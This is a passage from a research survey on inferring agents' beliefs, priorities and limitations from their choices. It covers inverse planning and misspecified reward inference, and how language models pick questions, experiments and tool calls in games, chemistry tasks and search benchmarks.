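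|---|---|---|
| Maze | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The large improvement in the maze is a best case, because the simulated agents followed the same model the researchers were fitting. With people, the budget model made little difference to accuracy, but the inferred budgets were still informative. They were larger for stronger chess players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest players appeared to use words literally, while stronger players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them.

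### Planners that stop early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models a player that looks ahead for a while, carries out a partial plan, and then plans again from where it ends up. The observer infers both the player's goal and its successive plans. In one example, a player uses up a key to get closer to a blue gem, without realising that it needs two other keys, and never reaches the gem. An observer using this model correctly infers that the player wanted the blue gem, whereas one who expected good planning might conclude that it wanted something else.

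The researchers showed eight people ten routes, six of which involved mistakes or failures, and asked them to guess the player's goal. The model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average guesses, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumed good planning with random mistakes. When a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, people took this as evidence of a new goal, whereas the random-mistake model treated it as another random mistake.

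An inference method can match human judgments and still be wrong, since human observers take shortcuts too. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 people the parts an agent had collected so far and asked them to guess what it was building. Their answers correlated at 0.92 with a model in which observers favour plans that are easy to predict, and at 0.77 with one in which observers consider every plan.

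Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. Three-quarters of the way through each route in the key-and-gem game, their early-stopping model ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, where chance was 33%. The random-mistake model did no better than chance because it could not finish its calculations. It reached 80% when the researchers gave it advance information about which situations would arise. The early-stopping model's main advantage in this game was that it needed far less computing.

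The method also worked reasonably well on players whose planning didn't match its model. With five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the key-and-gem game and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks. With simulated players whose planning differed from the model's, accuracy ranged from 43% to 90%.

### Forgetting and inattention

Limited memory requires a different model, because an agent that forgets can become less certain, or change its mind, without learning anything new. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give the example of someone who searches for their phone in unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it, though each choice makes sense given what they still remember.

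In their model, the agent's record of past observations can change at every step. The observer therefore has to recalculate the agent's belief from what the agent might now remember, instead of just updating the last belief as in the server example. The observer considers several possible memory limits and, for each one, many guesses at what the agent's memory contains, then updates the probability of each combination after every action the agent takes.

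In one test, a simulated agent had to look at an object in one room, remember it, and then choose the matching arm of a T-shaped maze. The observer recovered the agent's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. But the observer already knew how the maze worked and what kind of forgetting to look for, so it only had to estimate how severe the forgetting was.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that plan using only the parts of a scene they pay attention to, and infers which things attract too much or too little of their attention. The test used simulated driving in traffic scenes recorded on real roads.

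These methods correct for a limitation only if the observer includes it in the forward model, much as inverse active sensing inferred an agent's search rule along with its priorities. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it extremely difficult in practice to derive the full list of human biases by asking which shortcuts were efficient in the environment where people evolved. They note that this approach would also wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

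### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human behaviour will be completely accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of psychology and AI. It is therefore important to know whether priorities inferred with a nearly correct model will be nearly correct.

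In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same researchers prove that it may not. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite.

Their first result is that a small error in the predicted behaviour can lead an observer to infer almost the opposite reward function. This can happen under the softmax rule and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, because two almost opposite reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, an agent that slightly prefers to start with the login records might open them first 51% of the time, while one that slightly prefers to start with the disk report might do so 49% of the time. An observer whose model overlooks even a slight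 habit of opening whichever record is listed first could mistake one preference for the other. An agent that made the same choice 98% of the time would be harder to misread.

The second result concerns errors in what the observer thinks the agent's actions lead to. Suppose the observer believes that a restart works exactly half the time. A bonus of 1,000 points when it works and a penalty of 1,000 when it fails would cancel out on average, so the observer could not tell whether the agent's reward function included them. If restarts actually work 51% of the time, the bonus and penalty average a gain of 20 points per restart, which might outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Larger bonuses and penalties would have the same effect with a smaller error in the probability. Skalse and Abate prove that an error of any size can make the distance between the inferred reward and the true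 one at least half the maximum. The same is true of errors about the agent's impatience.

By contrast, being wrong about the agent's choice consistency does no harm by this measure, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. This result assumes that the observer knows exactly how often the agent chooses each action. With a short query log, the assumed consistency still matters, as it did in the server example.

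These are worst cases for agents that can see the full state of the world, so they do not apply directly to query logs. An observer may also be able to rule out strange combinations of bonuses and penalties in advance, for example by assuming that an agent cares only about wrong repairs and delays, but this helps only if the assumption is true.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that tiny biases can cause arbitrarily large errors if someone designs them to. But they proved that, under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour, so improving the model would improve the estimate. Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that many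 of its results need a further condition that may not hold in typical cases. They advise researchers to check inferred rewards carefully and to consider combining observed behaviour with other data.

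## Whether language models' questions and experiments follow their beliefs

To infer a language model's beliefs and priorities from its query log, an observer needs an accurate account of how such models choose their queries. Researchers have begun to study these choices in games and simulated laboratories, where they can calculate the value of each query.

### Questions in Battleship

Grand and colleagues published their version of Battleship in October 2025. Two players cooperate on an eight-by-eight board that hides four ships. The captain, who can't see the ships, may ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The spotter sees the whole board and answers the questions. The researchers had 42 people play 126 games in pairs, and kept 931 of the players' questions whose answers the annotators agreed on.

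They then had three language models, Meta's small Llama-4-Scout and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, each play captain in 54 games. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

To score a question, the researchers turn it into a short computer program, as Rothe and colleagues did. "Is there a ship in row A?" becomes a program that takes a complete board and returns yes or no. There are about a billion possible boards, so they sample boards that fit the tiles uncovered so far and give more weight to those that agree with the spotter's earlier answers. They then run the program on every board in the sample. If it returns yes for boards carrying 30% of the weight, there is a 30% chance that the true answer is yes. The researchers assume that one answer in ten is wrong, so this question would provide 0.46 bits of information on average, out of a maximum of 0.53.

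The table compares the captains. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models saw the whole board and answered the 931 questions directly.

| Captain | Average gain per question | Questions worth nothing | Questions per game | Correct answers as spotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 bits | 2.8% | 8.2 | 92.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.24 bits | 18.5% | 14.9 | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 bits | 14.6% | 14.1 | 67.7% |
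| GPT-5 | 0.47 bits | 0.2% | 8.0 | 92.4% |

GPT-5 asked better questions than people did and almost never wasted one. The two weaker models asked nearly twice as many questions per game and learned less from each.

### What a worthless question reveals

The gains in the table depend on an ideal player's probabilities. Nobody measured what the models believed. If a question has zero gain, an ideal player could have answered it from the board, but the model may still have been unsure of the answer.

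An observer who assumed that the captain reasoned ideally would struggle to explain such a question. Distrust of the spotter doesn't explain it, because the calculation already allows for wrong answers. Earlier answers can make a board unlikely but never rule it out, so, apart from sampling errors, a question has exactly zero value only when the tiles already uncovered are enough to settle its answer. Even a captain who distrusted every answer would therefore learn nothing by asking it.

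The observer could attribute these questions to low choice consistency. Suppose half the questions a model considers are worth nothing and the other half 0.5 bits. Llama-4-Scout's 18.5% then implies a consistency of about 3 per bit, and GPT-5's 0.2% implies about 12. In the worked example with the failed server, the same two choices would favour the skewed prior by 2.5 to 1 at a consistency of 3, and by about 24 to 1 at 12.

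But consistency doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model. Grand and colleagues also had models play *Guess Who?*, in which the player has eight questions to identify one of 100 characters from a written list of their features. Only 0.6% of Llama-4-Scout's questions were worthless, which under the same assumption implies a consistency of about 10. GPT-4o asked no worthless questions. The most likely explanation is that these models had trouble reading the Battleship board, which they received as a grid of numbers. Even with every ship in view, Llama-4-Scout answered people's questions correctly only 62% of the time, when guessing would get about half right.

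The weaker models also failed to use useful information they had obtained when choosing their shots. When a program chose the shots instead, using the answers to each model's own questions, Llama-4-Scout's targeting score rose from 0.37 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.45 to 0.73. GPT-5's score hardly changed from 0.72. An observer who assumed that the models updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule after every answer would therefore credit the weaker ones with knowledge that didn't guide their play. That assumption looks much safer for GPT-5.

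The number of questions a model asks is also hard to interpret. There was no penalty for asking up to 15 questions, yet GPT-5 asked only about eight. A system that combined Llama-4-Scout with a program used all 15 and needed slightly fewer shots than GPT-5 (21 against 23). The program picked the best of Llama-4-Scout's suggested questions and decided when and where to shoot. An observer who applied the stopping rule from the section on priorities would have to infer that GPT-5 dislikes asking questions, although nothing in the game explains such a dislike.

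### Guesses and tests in the 2-4-6 task

In the version of Wason's 2-4-6 task that Jhaveri and colleagues published in April 2026, the model must state its current guess before every test. The task therefore records at least part of what the model believes, whereas Battleship does not record the captain's beliefs.

Each game starts with a triple that fits four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, the triple −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes a new triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. To classify each test, the researchers had another language model turn the guess into a program and ran the program on the proposed triple. A manual check of 200 classifications found three errors.

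They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, three of them both with and without written reasoning, giving 11 settings with 80 games each. The table gives the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's guess to tests that fitted it, and the share of games in which the model found the rule. The last two columns give the same figures after the researchers told the model to "think in opposites", which means picking a feature of the last triple and testing a triple with the opposite feature.

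| Model | Contradicting tests per fitting test | Success | The same ratio, with opposites | Success with opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without written reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6% | 0.30 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23% | 0.90 | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33% | 0.63 | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 21% | 0.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 0.17 | 16% |
| *With written reasoning* | | | | |
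| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 0.35 | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 0.26 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 0.54 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 0.48 | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 0.75 | 78% |

Every model favoured tests that fitted its guess over tests that contradicted it. Most of the hidden rules were broad, as in Wason's original task, and within each group the models that ran more contradicting tests tended to do better. But the share of contradicting tests isn't a simple measure of skill, because written reasoning made all three Qwen3 models more successful and their tests more one-sided. GPT-4o's tests seem not to have helped it, since in every game it won without the added instruction, its first guess was right before it had run any tests.

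A second remedy was to have the models look for two rules, one for the triples called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. The answer "MED" replaced "no", so those triples became examples of a rule the model was looking for. In the six settings with written reasoning, the average success rate across both remedies was 56%, up from 42%. In the five settings without it, thinking in opposites raised the rate from 19% to 25%, but looking for two rules lowered it to 13%.

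Knowing about this one-sided habit can help an observer who can't see the model's stated guess to infer it. Suppose there are two candidate guesses, each covering half of all triples, and the model tests a triple that fits only one of them. If its tests are otherwise random, the odds in favour of the guess that fits are one divided by the ratio in the table. A single test gives odds of about 7 to 1 for Qwen3-32B with written reasoning, but less than 2 to 1 when the model is told to think in opposites. The instruction therefore makes the model a better experimenter but also makes its guess harder to infer from its tests, at least for an observer who relies on this habit alone.

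The stated guess is a slightly unreliable record of what the model believes. The researchers took 100 guesses by Qwen3-8B and had the model guess again ten times from the same point in the game. On average, 82% of the new guesses agreed with the original. In 12 of the 100 cases, the original differed from the model's most common guess. A one-line guess also leaves out how confident the model was and which alternatives it was considering.

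In a further check, the researchers gave three of the models a list of compatible rules and told them that all were equally likely. Qwen3-32B then ran as many contradicting tests as fitting ones, up from about one for every seven before. The comparison is rough because these games were much shorter, with only four tests each. Still, it suggests that part of the apparent reluctance to challenge a favourite guess comes from failing to think of alternatives.

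Training can also change the habit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed while thinking in opposites. Without any special instruction, the fine-tuned model found the rule in 64% of games, up from 41%, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. It also ran more contradicting tests in a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. Its score on school mathematics problems stayed the same. An observer who had measured the habit in the original model would therefore misread the fine-tuned one, even if the two knew much the same things.

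### Choosing experiments in chemistry and biology

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues studied newer models on a task closer to real research. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 planned experiments whose results other scientists had already published, so the researchers could look up each outcome immediately.

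One of the seven datasets covers 1,728 combinations of conditions for a reaction, drawn from 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. In each of ten rounds, a model chose five combinations and then saw their yields. The other datasets included proteins, short peptides and metal catalysts. No arrangement of models and prompts clearly beat the average of the standard statistical methods across the datasets.

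The researchers varied what the models knew at the start. One prompt gave the chemicals' real names and properties. Another usually replaced the names with labels such as "ligand 1" but kept the properties. A third disguised the task as a search through combinations of unrelated things such as cars and trees.

### Beliefs inferred from a batch

Akke and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose. For each component, such as the ligand, they wanted the probability the model gave to each option of being part of the best combination. Their formula comes down to

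inferred belief in an option = (times it appears in the batch + 1) / (batch size + number of options)

If three of the five experiments in a batch use the same ligand, the inferred belief in it is 4/17, or 24%. A ligand that appears in none gets 1/17, or 6%.

For comparison, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning behind each batch and judged how probable the model being studied thought each option was. Over 13,484 reasoning traces, these stated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the beliefs inferred from the batches. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.55.

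The two measures are not fully independent. GPT-5-mini was given the model's final choices as well as its reasoning, so the correlation could be high partly because it gave high probabilities to whatever the model had chosen. The researchers acknowledge this and offer some evidence that GPT-5-mini did more than copy the choices. In 35% of batches, an option it rated highest for some component did not appear in the batch. It also gave chosen options an average probability of 32% when the model had offered a hypothesis about them, and 14% when it had not. Other judge models gave similar ratings, but they were given the same text, so their agreement doesn't remove the problem. A stricter test would hide the final choices from the judge, or check whether the beliefs stated in one round predict the choices in the next.

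The batches may also be an imperfect measure of belief, because the formula has no forward model of the kind described in earlier sections. It counts every choice as evidence that the agent believes the option is best, but an agent may test an unfamiliar ligand, for example, just because nobody has tried it. About 40% of the hypotheses in the models' reasoning were exploratory in this way.

The researchers used both measures to study how the models reacted to results. A rational agent can't predict which way its own belief will move next, because if it expected to become more confident, it would be more confident already. But the models' beliefs moved predictably, shifting too far with each new batch of results and then tending to shift back.

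Overreaction is hard to measure because errors in reading a belief create the same pattern. If an agent's true belief stays at 50% and one reading comes out at 60%, the next will probably be lower, and the agent will appear to have overreacted. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each change with a reading taken before the change began, whose error should be unrelated. The correction removed the false signal when they tested it on a simulated rational agent. It works only if reading errors don't persist from round to round, but they might if the judge kept misunderstanding the same remark. If the result holds, an observer who uses Bayes' rule to predict a model's beliefs will underestimate how far they move after each batch.

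### Priors that showed in the choices

Some choices did reveal what a model already believed. In the reaction described above, the best ligand is the obscure CgMe-PPh, but chemists write more often about X-Phos. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose each.

| Prompt | CgMe-PPh | X-Phos |
|---|---|---|
| Real names and properties | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Disguised as an unrelated task | 48.5% | 12.3% |

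The possible experiments and their results were identical in both cases, so the difference must come from what GPT-5.4 associated with the chemistry. When the prompt gave the properties but not the names, it chose the best ligand 22.3% of the time. This comparison avoids a recurring difficulty in the earlier sections, because the model has the same search habits under both prompts and only the prior knowledge it can use changes.

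GPT-5.4's reasoning suggests that it sometimes overlooked the ligand CgMe-PPh and sometimes thought poorly of it, but its choices alone don't distinguish between the two. It never mentioned the ligand in a fifth of its campaigns. In the others, it sometimes called the ligand "unknown, high risk", and after naming it, chose it much less often than most of the other models did.

An agent's first batch is especially informative, since no results have yet affected its beliefs. One dataset covered the enzyme TrpB, which is named after the amino acid tryptophan. When the prompt named the enzyme, tryptophan's share of the models' first choices rose from 4.8% to 6.5%, although tryptophan is rare among the best variants. The shift was so small that the researchers could detect it only by pooling many campaigns. Names had a much clearer effect in another dataset, where every model's first batch included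 one of the three best combinations, out of fewer than 200, when the prompt used the real names, but no model's did so consistently when the names were removed. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised the answers, and dropped the dataset from their main results.

### Meaning to explore

To find out what the models were looking for, Akke and colleagues split each choice into two parts. They fitted a statistical model to the results so far, which gave every candidate experiment a predicted value, μ, and a measure of how uncertain that prediction was, σ. They then described the choices with a softmax rule:

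P(experiment) ∝ exp(V × μ + U × σ)

The weight V is high when an agent chooses experiments that should turn out well. U is positive when the agent favours experiments with uncertain outcomes and negative when it avoids them.

For language models with written reasoning, U was about −3, with σ measured in standard deviations. When two experiments had the same predicted value, a model was about 20 times less likely to choose the one that was more uncertain by one standard deviation. The models also chose experiments close to those they had already seen, closer than the ones chosen by a statistical method that ignores uncertainty and always picks the highest predicted value.

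The models proposed to explore in 92% of their reasoning traces, and 94% of their exploratory hypotheses named at least one option that they then included in the batch. This conflicts with reading a U of −3 as a priority, which would mean that the agent strongly dislikes the unknown. But how strongly a model said it wanted to explore in a given round did not correlate with how far its experiments were from earlier ones or how rare their components were, and it correlated only weakly with how many new options the model tried.

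These findings are compatible because a language model can regard an experiment as exploration even when it differs little from earlier ones. For example, the language model might try a new solvent but keep the ligand, base, concentration and temperature of its best experiment. That tests something new, but the statistical model could already predict the outcome fairly well.

### How inability can look like a preference

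Part of the problem is the list of options used to estimate U. The researchers compared each chosen experiment with 64 others drawn at random from the whole set. In the reaction with 1,728 combinations, only 21 differ from a given combination in a single component, so on average the 64 would include fewer than one of them. Suppose an agent considers only those 21 neighbours and always picks the most uncertain. Nearly all the random alternatives will be further from the data, and so more uncertain, than anything it considered. The fit will therefore give this agent a negative U, while an observer who knew which options it had considered would conclude that it seeks uncertainty.

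Misjudging uncertainty would have a similar effect. The σ in the formula comes from the researchers' statistical model, and a language model's estimates of which outcomes are hard to predict may be quite different.

Akke and colleagues tried several changes that help to separate an inability to explore from a dislike of uncertainty. They added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty for later rounds, but they tried only one wording, and it had almost no effect on how far the models explored. They also gave the models a tool that ranked the candidates using a statistical method, which the models could choose to have favour uncertain candidates. An agent that disliked uncertainty could have used the tool to avoid it. Instead, U moved about halfway towards its value for statistical methods that seek uncertainty, and the models' stated wish to explore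 began to match what they did.

Removing the table of past results from the prompt had the largest effect. The models could still learn from those results, but only through the tool. Their choices then became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of a standard statistical method that deliberately explores, and matched their stated intentions more closely. The researchers had also switched off the tool's filters for these runs, so they tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that removing the table accounted for most of the effect. They conclude that the models are "context-sticky", meaning that their choices cluster around whatever examples they are shown.

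This is good evidence against a simple dislike of the unknown, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A model that can't see past results has to rely more on the tool, so some of the added exploration may come from the tool. The researchers couldn't remove the table for models without the tool, because those models would then have had no way to learn from their experiments. Removing the table also didn't clearly improve the results.

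The same model can seem to have different priorities depending on how its operator presents the data. If the operator moved old results out of the prompt and into a searchable database, the agent might begin to test less familiar options, and an observer who inferred its priorities from the log could mistake this for a change in what it wanted.

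## Whether a tool call shows that a model does not know

When a language model searches the web before answering, the obvious explanation is that it was unsure of the answer. A rational model would search only if it expected the search to help enough. Zeng, You and colleagues (April 2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the rule as

P(correct with tool) − P(correct from memory) > (λ / R) × (extra cost of using the tool)

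where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight the model gives to costs.

Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and loses 0.05 points for each search, and a search leads to the right answer 95% of the time. The model should then search whenever its chance of being right without searching is below 90%. If the penalty were eight times as large, the threshold would fall to 55%. With no penalty, the threshold would rise to 95%, and the model should look up almost everything. So even a rational tool call shows only that the model's confidence was below some threshold, and an observer can't work out the threshold without knowing the penalty.

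A model that doesn't know the answer may also have good reason not to call a tool, because the tool seems unlikely to help. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's need for help from the benefit of a particular tool. Need depends only on the model and the question, while the benefit also depends on what the tool will return.

### News and textbook facts

The rule works best when it is clear whether a model could know the answer to each question. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, October 2026) tested five commercial products on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half asked about details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed postdated the models' training data. The other half asked for well-known facts, and every model answered at least 98% of those correctly without searching. Each product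 could use its vendor's search tool or choose "not enough information".

The table shows how often three of the products searched. The last two columns split the news questions by whether they contained an explicit cue to recency, such as "latest", "November" or a recent year.

| Product | Well-known facts | All news questions | News, with a cue | News, without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
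| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

The study provides little evidence about the other two products. Its code recorded every Gemini 2.5 Flash answer as a search, and nobody checked its method of detecting searches by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers also scored each product from −1 to 1, adding points when it searched and then answered correctly and subtracting points for most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on news questions with a cue and less than 0.6 on those without one. The researchers sorted the questions into these two groups afterwards rather than removing cues from any question, so the groups may differ in other ways.

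The wording of the question therefore seems to be part of the trigger. It can't be all of it, because both products still searched on about four in five news questions without a cue. But those questions also asked about obscure details, and a model could learn to search for anything that looks like news without assessing its own knowledge. Only one of the 200 questions about well-known facts contained a cue, so a better test would add "as of November 2025" to such questions and check whether the products then searched.

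The researchers told the models to search only for current information or obscure facts they did not know, so a model that reacted to the word "latest" may just have been following that instruction. Because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini never received the instruction, yet it behaved much like Grok 4 Fast. The instruction therefore cannot explain its sensitivity to cues.

Mistral Small's results show why an observer should treat calls and missing calls separately. The model searched on 39 of 191 news questions and on none of the well-known ones, so a search was strong evidence that it did not know the answer. Not searching was almost no evidence that it knew, because on 90 of the other 152 news questions it chose "not enough information" even though it had a tool that could have supplied the information.

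### Questions closer to the boundary

Most questions are harder to classify than these, because a model may answer them correctly on some attempts and not on others. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four small models 817 factual questions and 4,000 arithmetic problems, each ten times without tools. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it failed at least once. They then offered the models a search tool for the factual questions and a calculator for the arithmetic problems.

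The figure in the "odds" columns, calculated from their counts, is the call rate when the model needed the tool divided by the call rate when it did not. By Bayes' rule, a call multiplies the odds that the model needed the tool by this number.

| Model | Search: needed | Search: not needed | Odds × | Calculator: needed | Calculator: not needed | Odds × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% | 2.1 | 26% | 14% | 1.8 |
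| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 1.8 | 76% | 45% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% | 1.5 | 25% | 31% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 1.2 | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |

Tool calls are weak signals that a model needs help. Qwen3-8B needed help with 26% of the factual questions overall, and with 39% of those on which it searched. Llama-3.2-3B was slightly less likely to need the calculator on questions where it used it than on questions where it did not.

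One reason for the weak results is that a model can be ignorant without being unsure. The factual questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. A model that confidently believes a misconception needs to search, but its own probabilities give it no reason to. Its failure to call the tool would be good evidence that it believes its answer, but poor evidence that it knows the correct one.

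Models also differ widely in how often they call tools on the same questions. Wu and colleagues asked seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched, Llama-3.2-3B always did, and the other five searched for between 30% and 95% of the entities. If a model always searches, we can't infer what it knows from the fact that it searched.

The most capable of the seven, GPT-5.5, searched on 32% of entities. The best policy in hindsight would have searched on 39%, so the total was reasonable, but GPT-5.5 seems to have chosen the wrong cases. It scored 0.85 on average, the same as without searching, while the best policy would have scored 0.94. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the best policy picks the better of two answers after both have been marked. GPT-5.5 also sometimes searched for entities that it had reported needing no help with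 in a separate run without the tool. GPT-OSS-120B's searches mostly matched its reported need for help.

### Tool calls and measured knowledge

Zeng and colleagues used a finer measure of knowledge. They had each model attempt mathematics problems 1,024 times without tools and used the share of correct answers to estimate what it could do unaided. They then let it attempt each problem eight times with a Python interpreter, which runs code the model writes.

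Tool calls did not become rarer as models' unaided success rate rose, though they should have if models called tools because they were unsure. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it solved more than 90% of the time unaided. It often made no call on problems it solved less than 20% of the time, and Gemini 3 often made none either.

A broader comparison of 16 models gave a similar result. On a test of school mathematics, the six leading commercial and open models averaged 0.53 tool calls on problems they usually solved unaided and 0.58 on the rest. But GPT-5.2 doubled its calls on the harder problems, from 0.10 to 0.20, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer calls on them than on the easier ones.

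The researchers offer two explanations. The first, which they call a "knowledge epistemic illusion", is that models underestimate their own knowledge. To test it, they trained models to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over solutions with many. Calls fell by 23% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for ReTool-32B, and accuracy rose slightly. But this training could have weakened a habit of running code without changing what the models thought they knew. A model that judged its own ability perfectly and ran code anyway would also have produced the flat call rates.

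Their second explanation, the reward used in training, has better support. Many tool-using models are trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This sets λ to zero in the rule above, so even a tiny improvement in accuracy justifies a call. During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. When the researchers continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call, the average on three tests fell from 5.1 to 1.7, with almost no change in accuracy.

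The penalised model had probably learned to skip calls that contributed little, but an observer who treated calls as a measure of doubt would have concluded that it had become much more confident. The experiments used only Python and mathematics, so the effect on web searches may be different.

### Signals inside the model

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that models register when they need a tool but fail to act on it. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would fail without a tool. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models. Yet the same models called tools freely on easy tasks, with Llama-3.3-70B making 1,482 calls on 750 of them.

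Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap. They compared whether each question needed a tool call, whether a probe indicated that it did, and whether the model made one. Most of the mismatches arose between the probe's reading and the model's action. When they used the probe to force or block calls on new questions, the share of mismatches fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and from 30% to 20% on factual questions.

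These probes may be detecting the difficulty of the question rather than the model's assessment of its own ability. Long numbers make arithmetic harder, and a probe can detect them whether or not the model treats them as a reason for doubt. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues' probes did worse on factual questions, whose wording gives little hint of how hard they are.

### Querying a source already judged useless

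A more direct test is to ask the model what it thinks of the results it is getting. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents two-step factual questions, each with its own ten-paragraph collection to search. An agent could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. In some runs, the search returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions, either throughout, for only the first one to three results, or from the third result onward.

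After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model whether the result had been useful. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question could not affect its next action. The models whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time.

Most of the agents kept searching even after repeated useless results. After five in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284, although it answered 114 of them correctly when the researchers forced it to stop there. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, since it stopped somewhat more readily after a longer run of useless results. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

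Longer searches contain more useless results, so the researchers compared decisions at the same step. They tested whether an agent was more likely to answer when every result so far had been useless than when at least one had been useful. The four open models were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer when every result had been useless. One useful result may give an agent good reason to answer, which could explain the difference. A further analysis that allowed for this still found no increase in stopping to answer as useless results accumulated, at least for the three smaller models.

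The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Permission to answer from memory** made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, often before it had seen any genuine result, and hardly affected the other two small models.
- **A stated limit of eight actions** made the small models wait for the last one. When the limit was 16, they waited for the sixteenth.
- **A written rule to stop after five useless results** had a partial effect on two of the four open models.
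- **A running count of useless results** did not make the small models stop on the count.
- **An enforced rule**, under which the software allowed only a final answer after five useless results, raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

If calls are free, an agent can reasonably wait for a known deadline because it can still answer at the end. The better test used a prompt that deducted 0.05 points per call from a score of 1 for a correct answer, so a call was worth making only if it raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The small models still waited for the deadline, and only Qwen3-32B based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

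This makes it harder to infer an agent's priorities from when it stops searching. Most of these agents had already dismissed the failing source's results, but an observer who saw one search it seven times would normally conclude that the agent still expected something useful or badly feared a wrong answer. Doubling the limit would have made the small agents look twice as cautious. If the software enforces a stopping rule, when an agent stops depends on the software's threshold as well as the agent's judgments.

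The agents' next choice of source sometimes revealed their judgments. When the researchers added a working backup source, Qwen3-32B had switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, but Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. For some models, a change of source is better evidence of what they think than a decision to stop.

### Why models make calls they do not need

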